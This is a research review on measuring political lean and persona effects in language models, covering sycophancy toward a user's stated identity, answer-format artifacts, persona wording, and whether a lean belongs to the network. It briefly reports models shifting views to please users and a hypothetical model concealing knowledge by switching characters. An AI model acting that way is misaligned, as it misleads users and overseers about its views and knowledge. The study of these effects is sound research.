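In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the user's identity, the user's stated opinion and the model's persona in one experiment. Thirteen models wrote commentaries of up to 200 words on 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as one of nine types from Pew's political typology, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. Three language models, two of them among the 13, scored the commentaries from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

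Describing the user moved all 13 models toward the politics of that type of user. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. These shifts are far more balanced than those Törnberg and Schimmel found. The difference supports a ceiling effect in their result, because the task here, a commentary on a two-sided news item, leaves room to move in either direction.

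The models that responded most to the user's identity tended to respond least to the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 moved against the stated opinion. A model can therefore look resistant to sycophancy in a test that gives it only opinions, yet change its position considerably when it is told who the user is. When the prompt contained both identity and opinion, the shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts.

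Five of the models also did the task with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona explained 11–25% of the variation in the commentaries' positions but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved the model from its starting point. The effects of persona and user were mostly additive, so a model playing a conservative was still about as easy for a user to move.

Assigning a persona therefore doesn't remove the asker's influence. The experiment can't show whether the models have a lean of their own, because it included no human commentaries to compare with theirs. It may also overstate how much models adapt without encouragement, since the prompt asked for an analysis for a user with the stated background.

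*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, May 2024) compared prompts in which the user claims to be a politician ("I am") with prompts that tell the model to play one ("You are"). The models it tested are now out of date. ChatGPT-3.5 responded to 418 statements from a German voting advice website, and the study scored its agreement with each party from 0 to 100. Its score for the right-wing AfD was 43 with no politician mentioned, 55 when the user claimed to be the party's parliamentary leader Alice Weidel, and 56 when the model played Weidel. Even then, 78% of its original distance from the AfD's positions remained, and it agreed more with the conservative CDU-CSU and the economically liberal FDP, at 64 each.

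In newer models, the asker's stated politics also matter much more than their demographics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, along with 2,700 user profiles. Describing the user as liberal or conservative shifted the models' answers in that direction, and the effect was much larger than that of race, gender, age or education.

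### Forced choices and free answers

Most political tests require the model to take a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test's statements and four answer options without requiring a choice. Four of the models never chose an option, and the most compliant model chose one 76% of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled replies without a choice, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides.

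Researchers usually prevent neutral answers by adding an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options." The resulting default is the model's answer when it can't remain neutral, which may differ from what it tells a user who simply asks about the subject.

Small changes in wording also affected the size of the lean. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 leaned left-libertarian under both wordings.

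Röttger and colleagues still required the two models they tested with free text to take a side. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened, which suggests that the multiple-choice format made them agree too readily. On most social statements, agreement moves the compass score toward authoritarianism, so correcting for the excess agreement would by itself make the models look more libertarian. Most of the changes on social statements were toward libertarianism.

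Later studies disagree about whether newer models lean left in free text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a post-trained model completed open-ended sentences with a balanced list of perspectives, which a classifier placed slightly on the Republican side of its boundary. It suggests that forced choices may produce the left-wing lean in other studies. But in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the default free-form replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal when rated by people. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because they cover several model families and don't depend on where a classifier draws its boundary. Forced choice can change the size of a lean, but it probably doesn't account for the whole lean.

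Free-text answers also depend on how the question describes the issue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced politically loaded terms in otherwise identical questions, for example writing "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". This reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Across multiple-choice and free-text answers, the average difference was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It was 1.14 points when the question contained a political premise, such as that immigrants contribute to economic growth or strain public services. Agreement with the premise may explain part of this.

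*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that the filler text that keeps a prompt template grammatical for users on different political sides is rarely neutral, and that it shifts estimates of the model's position.

A model's apparent default can depend on whether the question offers a neutral option. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. It may have learned to avoid such comparisons, in which case the neutral option could hide a default, so this doesn't prove that it would treat everyone equally in practice. But a preference that appears only when the model has to state one is weak evidence of how it would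 act.

### Option order, labels and scales

When researchers read the probabilities of answer letters, a model's preference for a letter can look like an opinion. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They measured each model's preference for the letter A as

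A-bias = *P*(A) − 1/*k*

where *P*(A) is the average probability of A over different orders of the answers, and *k* is the number of answers. A model with no preference for the letter scores zero.

One example question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. The model gave A 82% and B 11% with the answers in one order, and A 80% and B 15% with the order reversed. After rescaling to total 100%, the answer labeled A received 88% in the first order and 84% in the second, for an A-bias of 0.36. Averaging over both orders gives "yes" and "no" about half each, although most people would answer "no".

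All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A". When their responses were averaged over the possible answer orders, the base models split their probability almost evenly among the answers to every question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4, the closest to the census data, was closer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly will appear to match whichever group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on Pew's questions and the World Values Survey too. In the Pew data, moderates and people on lower incomes had some of the most evenly spread answers, while widowed people and those over 65 had some of the least. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models matched the first two groups well and the last two poorly. These matches may therefore depend more on how much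 each group's members disagree with one another than on whose opinions the models learned.

The census questions ask for facts about an unspecified person, so they give a model little basis for choosing any particular answer. But base models have the same problem with political questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites recent research concluding that surveys can't measure base models' political bias because the answers vary too much with the phrasing.

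Newer post-trained models may instead be far too certain. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. The model could be favoring the answer itself or the letter beside it, and only changing the order of the options would show which. In the Korean survey, GPT-6-luna still favored easier housing loans after the options were reordered. Option order also can't explain the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found, because the options were the same for every asker.

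Changing the answer format can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between countries. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries. When they reversed the scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem closest to one country in one format and to a different country in another. Nguyen and Ahmad also found this problem with the cultural map.

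In a separate test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Requiring an explanation before the rating changed the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Such instability also appears in tasks that don't ask a model directly about its values.

The evidence from Khan and colleagues that country personas fail is less convincing. The distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between countries with one country prompt, and 1.94 times with an optimized prompt. But if each country's position is an average over many respondents, countries will be closer together than individual people are, so a single real respondent could also have a ratio well above 1. The difference between the two prompts is more informative because it shows how much a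 poor result can depend on one prompt's wording.

### Nine ways to word a persona

Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or gave the identity in an interview format. It also either stated the identity in ordinary language, listed it by category ("a person of gender 'female'") or suggested it through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

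Interview prompts and names made the personas' self-descriptions less stereotyped. The most extreme difference was in language. Although all the prompts were in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in another language when a third-person prompt named the ethnicity, and none when the prompt was an interview.

Survey answers changed much less. For OLMo-2-7B, which came closest to real people on 100 Pew questions, the average distance from their answers was 0.14 with a direct prompt, 0.12 with an interview that stated the identity, and 0.14 with an interview that used only a name. A prompt that avoids stereotypes in free text therefore doesn't necessarily produce more accurate opinions. Lutz and colleagues kept the answer options in one order, so some of the remaining distance may come from the models' tendency to pick certain positions or letters.

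Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for the user's identity in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They indicated the user's age, gender or race to seven models through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, with two versions of each, and collected about 10.5 million replies on subjects including health, salaries and politics.

Results with different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, yet the cues led to different conclusions about bias. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, 20 had significant differences between groups when the user stated the attribute, 9 did with real past conversations, and only 1 did when a name appeared in the system prompt, which contains the developer's general instructions. Results can correlate highly and still lead to different conclusions because most of the variation comes from the questions, while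 the differences between groups are small.

The type of cue could also change the direction of the difference. Past conversations often led to lower scores for white users and higher ones for Black users, but stating the user's race reversed this on two tasks. A researcher who tests only one cue may overstate an effect or miss one that another cue would show. The political tasks had the fewest significant differences, which fits Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' finding that demographics matter less than stated ideology.

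### Controls for a credible default

A claimed default is credible if its direction stays the same across reasonable versions of the test and its size exceeds the variation between them. The most important versions address different alternative explanations:

| What to vary | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| No asker, several nonpartisan askers, and partisans of both sides | Accommodation to the presumed asker |
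| Order and labels of the options | Preference for a position or letter |
| Statements worded in opposite directions, using each side's terms | Agreement with whatever the prompt says |
| Forced choice, a neutral option, and free text | Taking a side only because the format requires it |
| Several wordings of the persona | A response to one phrase rather than to the identity |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | Chance |

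To estimate a retained default, the researcher should vary the asker both with and without the persona. The prompt should describe the asker in a plain statement, such as "I am a retired teacher", kept separate from the model's own identity. If the persona's error changes with the asker, accommodation is at least part of the cause. If the error stays on the side of the default whoever asks, the lean is more likely to be independent of the asker.

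Such a test is practical. Four askers, two option orders, two directions of wording and two formats make 32 versions of each question. With 100 questions, that is 3,200 answers per persona, about a tenth as many as Törnberg and Schimmel collected. But a researcher who runs 32 versions has 32 chances to find a striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means choosing the versions and the analysis in advance. The final report should include the results from every version. Röttger and colleagues add that claims should be limited to the setting tested. For example, a model that leans one way in multiple-choice answers to an unnamed researcher may not lean that way in a speech it drafts for a conservative politician.

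## Whether a surviving default is a value of the network

When an answer stays the same under many personas, it is tempting to conclude that it comes from the network itself and not from any character it plays. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Some answers stay close to the model's default across many identities.
2. The way researchers ask the questions doesn't produce this.
3. The model knows how members of the group would answer.
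4. What remains isn't another character, such as the helpful Assistant, showing through.
5. The remaining lean therefore belongs to the network.

The evidence so far supports the first step for particular questions but not for a model's whole political outlook, because a label such as "right-authoritarian" moves large models most of the way across the political compass. The second step is also only partly supported, because the presumed asker, the answer format and the order of the options all affect the default. Even if a default passed every check on the measurement, the other steps would still need to be established.

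### Describing a group and simulating its members

If a model answers wrongly as a Republican because it is misinformed about Republicans, the error is not evidence of what the model favours. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested for this by having models express the same group's opinions in several ways. The questions came from Pew, international surveys, and a new survey about interest in reading 235 books.

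In one version, the model stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. In another, it wrote 30 answers in a row, as if 30 members of the group had replied. For some models, the researchers also read the probabilities of the answer letters. The scores below are total variation distances, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution, so 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much larger the error was for the 30 answers than for the stated percentages.

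| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Letter probabilities | Extra error from simulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not listed | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not listed | 44% |

All five models described groups' opinions more accurately than they reproduced them when answering as group members. This suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, because the models had information about those opinions that their simulated answers didn't fully reflect.

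Part of the gap is sampling error, because 30 answers can't reproduce a distribution exactly. Even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115. If this error and the model's own combine roughly as independent errors do (the square root of the sum of their squares), sampling would add about 8% to GPT-3.5's error and 12% to Opus's. Sampling error may therefore explain almost all of GPT-3.5's gap, but most of Opus's needs another explanation.

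The models' knowledge was also limited. Giving every option the same probability produced an error of 0.363, and even Opus's stated percentages reduced that by only about 38%. Some of the knowledge came from the prompt, because the scores average over two kinds of prompt, and one kind included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

These models are old, but Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar gap in three of four newer ones. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose predictions of a country's answers were more accurate than its in-character answers in only 7 of 13 combinations of country and language. On some subjects, a lack of information about the group remains a good explanation. GPT-5.4 predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. Researchers therefore have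 to check for each question whether a model can predict how a group would answer.

### A coin has no politics

A model can also describe a distribution accurately but fail to simulate it for reasons unrelated to values. Meister and colleagues gave models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and had them simulate a flip, a task in which neither answer expresses a value. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones and tended to concentrate on one side. The models did much better when they stated the probability in words or wrote out 30 flips.

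In a survey, the same habit would turn a group's majority view into near-unanimity, which can look like a surviving default. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and the model's default is 100% support. A persona that always gives the group's most common answer also scores 100%, so the retained share, *R*, is 1. If the default were 0%, the persona would still score 100%, but *R* would be −0.67, an overshoot.

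This changes how we should read the Korean survey. On six of the eight questions, most of GPT-6-sol's demographic personas chose the same side as the public majority. One of the six was flexible working hours, where *R* was 1.00, so the default may have played no part in that result. The personas sided with the default against the public majority only on tax benefits and environmental penalties. The public was almost evenly divided on both, with majorities of 56% and 54%, so a small error in estimating public opinion could explain those two results.

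Asking GPT-6-sol to predict the public's answers to those two questions would help. If it predicted a majority for tax benefits but only 15% of its personas chose them, neither ignorance of public opinion nor a habit of giving the most common answer would explain the result well.

### When the Assistant remains in the role

A model told to play someone else may partly remain the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character in the internal states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the numbers the network computed at a middle layer.

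The roles differed most along a direction running from bards, ghosts and similar figures to evaluators and consultants. The models' default state lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but far from either end of the other main directions. The Assistant Axis, which is the difference between the average default state and the average state in a role, points in nearly the same direction as the first.

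A role prompt doesn't always remove the Assistant. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues pushed its internal state along the axis, away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Across 50 roles, the same kind of push made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. The researchers had picked roles in which the Assistant tended to persist, so the experiment can't show how often it persists in general.

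The study also asked the characters about their identity rather than their views on issues such as taxes or abortion. But surveys may be especially likely to elicit the Assistant persona, because a multiple-choice question that calls for a one-letter reply is a well-defined task. In longer conversations, requests for such tasks and technical questions kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away.

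One could test whether the Assistant causes a surviving default by repeating a survey while pushing the model away from the Assistant in small steps. If the personas' answers moved from the default toward those of real people, the Assistant would be the likely source. The steps would have to be small because strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, which could itself change the answers.

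### A fact about a character or about the network

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to portray many characters when it trains on text, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it reasonable to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but much more doubtful to attribute them to the network.

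Their most relevant experiment has the model continue a user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. The user writes that they will flip a coin and ask for the solution to a simple probability problem if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant prefers. Its base model gave both results about equal probability.

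The Assistant's preferences can therefore affect what another speaker says, which they must do to affect a survey persona's answers. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, it may have learned to continue stories in ways that suit the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes. The 88% figure is consistent with all three. The influence isn't universal. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a computer file, much as a base model might.

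If the Assistant's opinions do show through in a persona's answers, the opinions come from the Assistant's post-training, but they show through because the network fails to keep its characters apart. This failure alone isn't a value of the network. Suppose developers repeated the training with only the Assistant's opinions changed, and every persona's opinions changed to match. The Assistant would then be the source of the lean, and the network would contribute only a tendency to mix its characters. The earlier experiment that retrained Mistral 7B on partisan answers is some evidence for this, since the model's partisan characters moved along with its default.

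A lean could also enter through the choice of character. Many people fit the description of a 70-year-old Republican woman in Texas. If the network portrays the more liberal of them too often, the simulated group will lean left, even though each woman's answers are consistent and none of them sounds like the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, which they call the router view. In their example, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 instead of portraying someone who lies. No character would be dishonest, but the system would still conceal information it contains. In a survey, such switching would be a fact about the network, though it would resemble a biased sample more than an opinion.

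### Who would hold the value?

A value in the full sense needs someone to hold it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which of the things associated with a language model, if any, could count as a mind. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that attributing beliefs and desires to a model doesn't predict its behaviour well.

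Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates for the mind stronger. One is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The other two also tie the mind to a persona, either within one conversation or for the model as a whole. In favour of the single conversation, they point out that the network reuses information it computed for earlier tokens, and that this information contains more than the written transcript does.

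If each conversation is a separate candidate for holding values, a silicon sample of 1,000 personas in 1,000 conversations contains 1,000 candidates. A lean they all share would be more like a regional accent than one individual's opinion. On views that attribute values to personas, the lean would belong to the personas, or to the Assistant if the Assistant is its source.

These objections allow a weaker claim, that the network is disposed to produce certain evaluations whatever its role. Surveys can provide evidence for such a disposition, but they can't show that anything cares about the outcome.

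### What a persona changes inside the network

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found that a political persona changes much more than we would expect if the network kept a fixed set of evaluations in every role. The study measured where 9,493 common words lay in Llama 3.1 8B along two directions, one from conservative to liberal and the other from bad to good. With no system prompt, words' positions on the two were almost uncorrelated (0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, more liberal words were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, more conservative words were closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

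Seven other models changed in similar ways. The changes also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences in word associations between liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input, to recognise uncontroversial true statements and morally acceptable actions. With no persona, the probes classified most contested liberal positions as true or acceptable, in line with the model's default answers. The personas changed these classifications. For contested conservative positions on moral questions, the median probability the probes assigned to "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

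More of the default survived on factual claims. The probes classified many conservative claims as untrue even under the conservative persona, and the model also rarely denied climate change when answering in that role. The surviving default therefore looks more like a belief about the world than a value. However, a language model wrote the statements and assigned them to a political side, so we don't know how many real conservatives would agree with the conservative ones.

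In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched more directly for preferences shared by every character. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict the Assistant's preferences from the network's internal state. They then used the same probe on six other personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. The probe's predictions still correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.24, which suggests that it detected more than what the Assistant likes.

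The probe also scored completed harmless tasks above harmful ones for the Assistant and reversed the order for the evil persona, so it seems to detect what the current character considers good. Adding the pattern it detects to the network's internal state changed which task the character chose for every persona tested, so the pattern affects choices as well as predicting them.

Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying preference shared by the personas by examining which personas the probes' errors resembled. The errors tended to resemble the persona the probe was trained on. After the researchers accounted for this, the errors most resembled a mathematician, with the Assistant second and about level with two other personas. They found no clear sign of a preference that influenced every persona.

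One political result looks like a surviving default. The test used statements based on Pew questions and compared the probe's scores for the two parties' positions. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the difference reversed when the prompt changed from a Democratic to a Republican persona. In Gemma, it was large under the Democratic prompt but close to zero under the Republican one, as if the Republican persona had cancelled a liberal lean without replacing it with a conservative one.

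The study is better evidence about prompted characters than about networks in general. When the researchers turned Qwen into a sadist by training instead of prompting, the Assistant's probe could no longer predict its preferences, and adding the pattern did not control its choices. Survey personas are prompted characters, but their opinions may not work the same way as choices between tasks.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, suggest how a default and a persona could operate at the same time. For each of ten basic values, such as tradition and power, they found one internal pattern when a model expressed the value unprompted and another, partly overlapping pattern when a prompt told it to prioritise the value. The part unique to the prompted pattern made the model more obedient to instructions, even in unrelated tasks, while the part unique to the unprompted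 pattern made its wording more varied.

Han and colleagues call the unprompted values "intrinsic", but they measured them in post-trained models without a system prompt, and such models normally answer as the Assistant under that condition. Showing that a value belongs to the network would require finding its pattern still active while the model plays a character with the opposite value.

### Four explanations for the same answer

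Three other things can produce a lean that looks like a value. A model may have a skewed estimate of what people say, perhaps because some members of a group write more than others. It may habitually give the most common answer, or its training may have made it reluctant to voice certain views. These explanations make different predictions:

| Source of the lean | The model's prediction for the group | The persona's answers | Further evidence |
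|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed estimate | Wrong | Match the prediction | Giving the model real survey figures corrects them |
| Habit of giving the most common answer | Roughly right | Near-unanimous for the group's majority, even against the default | The model makes the same error with a biased coin |
| Trained reluctance | Roughly right | Avoid offensive views, whichever side holds them | The model can describe the view but won't express it in character |
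| Value | Roughly right | Lean to the same side in every role | The lean also affects tasks that don't ask for an opinion |

Trained reluctance needn't involve any preference between political positions. Marks and colleagues compare it to a content filter on a simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in the text, and it changed the subject every time. A milder filter could remove a persona's harshest opinions about immigrants and leave the simulated group too moderate. Filtering is a poor explanation for a lean on questions about tax benefits, where neither answer is offensive.

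Inconsistent answers are another reason to doubt that a model has values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks whether a stable core of values governs a model's output or whether the output is largely chance. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were consistent on mathematics, but when they predicted the emoji in a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers to over half the queries across five runs, even at a temperature of 0.2. The emoji result is weak evidence against values, because several emojis may suit a tweet equally well, and someone who can't decide between them may still have firm views on torture. A better test would repeat questions on which the model's default is strongly one-sided.

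### Two models with the same survey results

Imagine a base model and an assistant-trained model that give identical results in a survey. Without a persona, 80% of each model's answers support a policy. When the models answer as conservatives, 60% of their answers support it, compared with 40% of real conservatives' answers, so *R* is 0.5 for both. The same is true of every other question and group in the survey.

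The base model has learned from text in which conservatives who support the policy write more often than those who oppose it. It therefore estimates support among conservatives at 60%, and its answers match that estimate. The assistant-trained model correctly estimates support at 40%, but its Assistant supports the policy, and this affects how the model plays conservatives. Both models produce the same survey results, so no analysis of those results could tell them apart.

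Asking the two models to describe conservatives' views would distinguish them. The base model may not follow instructions, so a researcher could give both models a news report that stops just before the percentage of conservatives who support the policy. The base model should continue with about 60%, and the other model with about 40%. Adding real poll results on similar questions should improve the base model's estimate more, because the other model's estimate is already right.

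The next test would push the assistant-trained model away from the Assistant character. If its conservative personas moved from 60% toward 40%, their lean would have come from that character. The same push should affect the base model less, but it might have some effect. Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in base models, where moving toward the Assistant end produces more characters who describe themselves as therapists or consultants.

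If the assistant-trained model's answers stayed at 60%, the lean might be more general. To test this, a researcher could ask both models to estimate how often legislative votes on the policy succeed, and then to finish stories about such a vote, told by different narrators, including characters unlike the Assistant. If the assistant-trained model made the policy pass much more often than it estimated, whoever the narrator was, the lean would extend beyond survey answers. The researcher would also have to repeat the test with a policy the model opposes, to rule out a simple preference for happy endings.

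Comparing the assistant-trained model with its earlier checkpoints could show when the lean appeared, but not whether it belongs to the Assistant or to the whole network. Real models may also have both faults, since an assistant-trained model starts as a base model and can keep the base model's skewed estimates.

### Does a perfect mimic have no values?

A model could match real people under every persona, so that *R* is 0 on every question where it can be measured, and still have values. Similarly, a novelist who writes convincing murderers may strongly oppose murder. Marks and colleagues describe a "faithful actor", who has goals but sets them aside while in character.

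A complete shift would be good evidence against a network-level value on those questions, because such a value should show in every role. But the Assistant could still have stable values of its own. In Gilg and colleagues' study, Gemma's preferences changed greatly between personas, but adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed the Assistant's preferences, which correlated at 0.975 with and without it.

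Values could also affect decisions that surveys don't record, such as which roles a model agrees to play and what it will do in them. A model might perfectly reproduce the opinions of elderly Texans in a survey but refuse to play an elderly Texan in a phone call meant to defraud her family.
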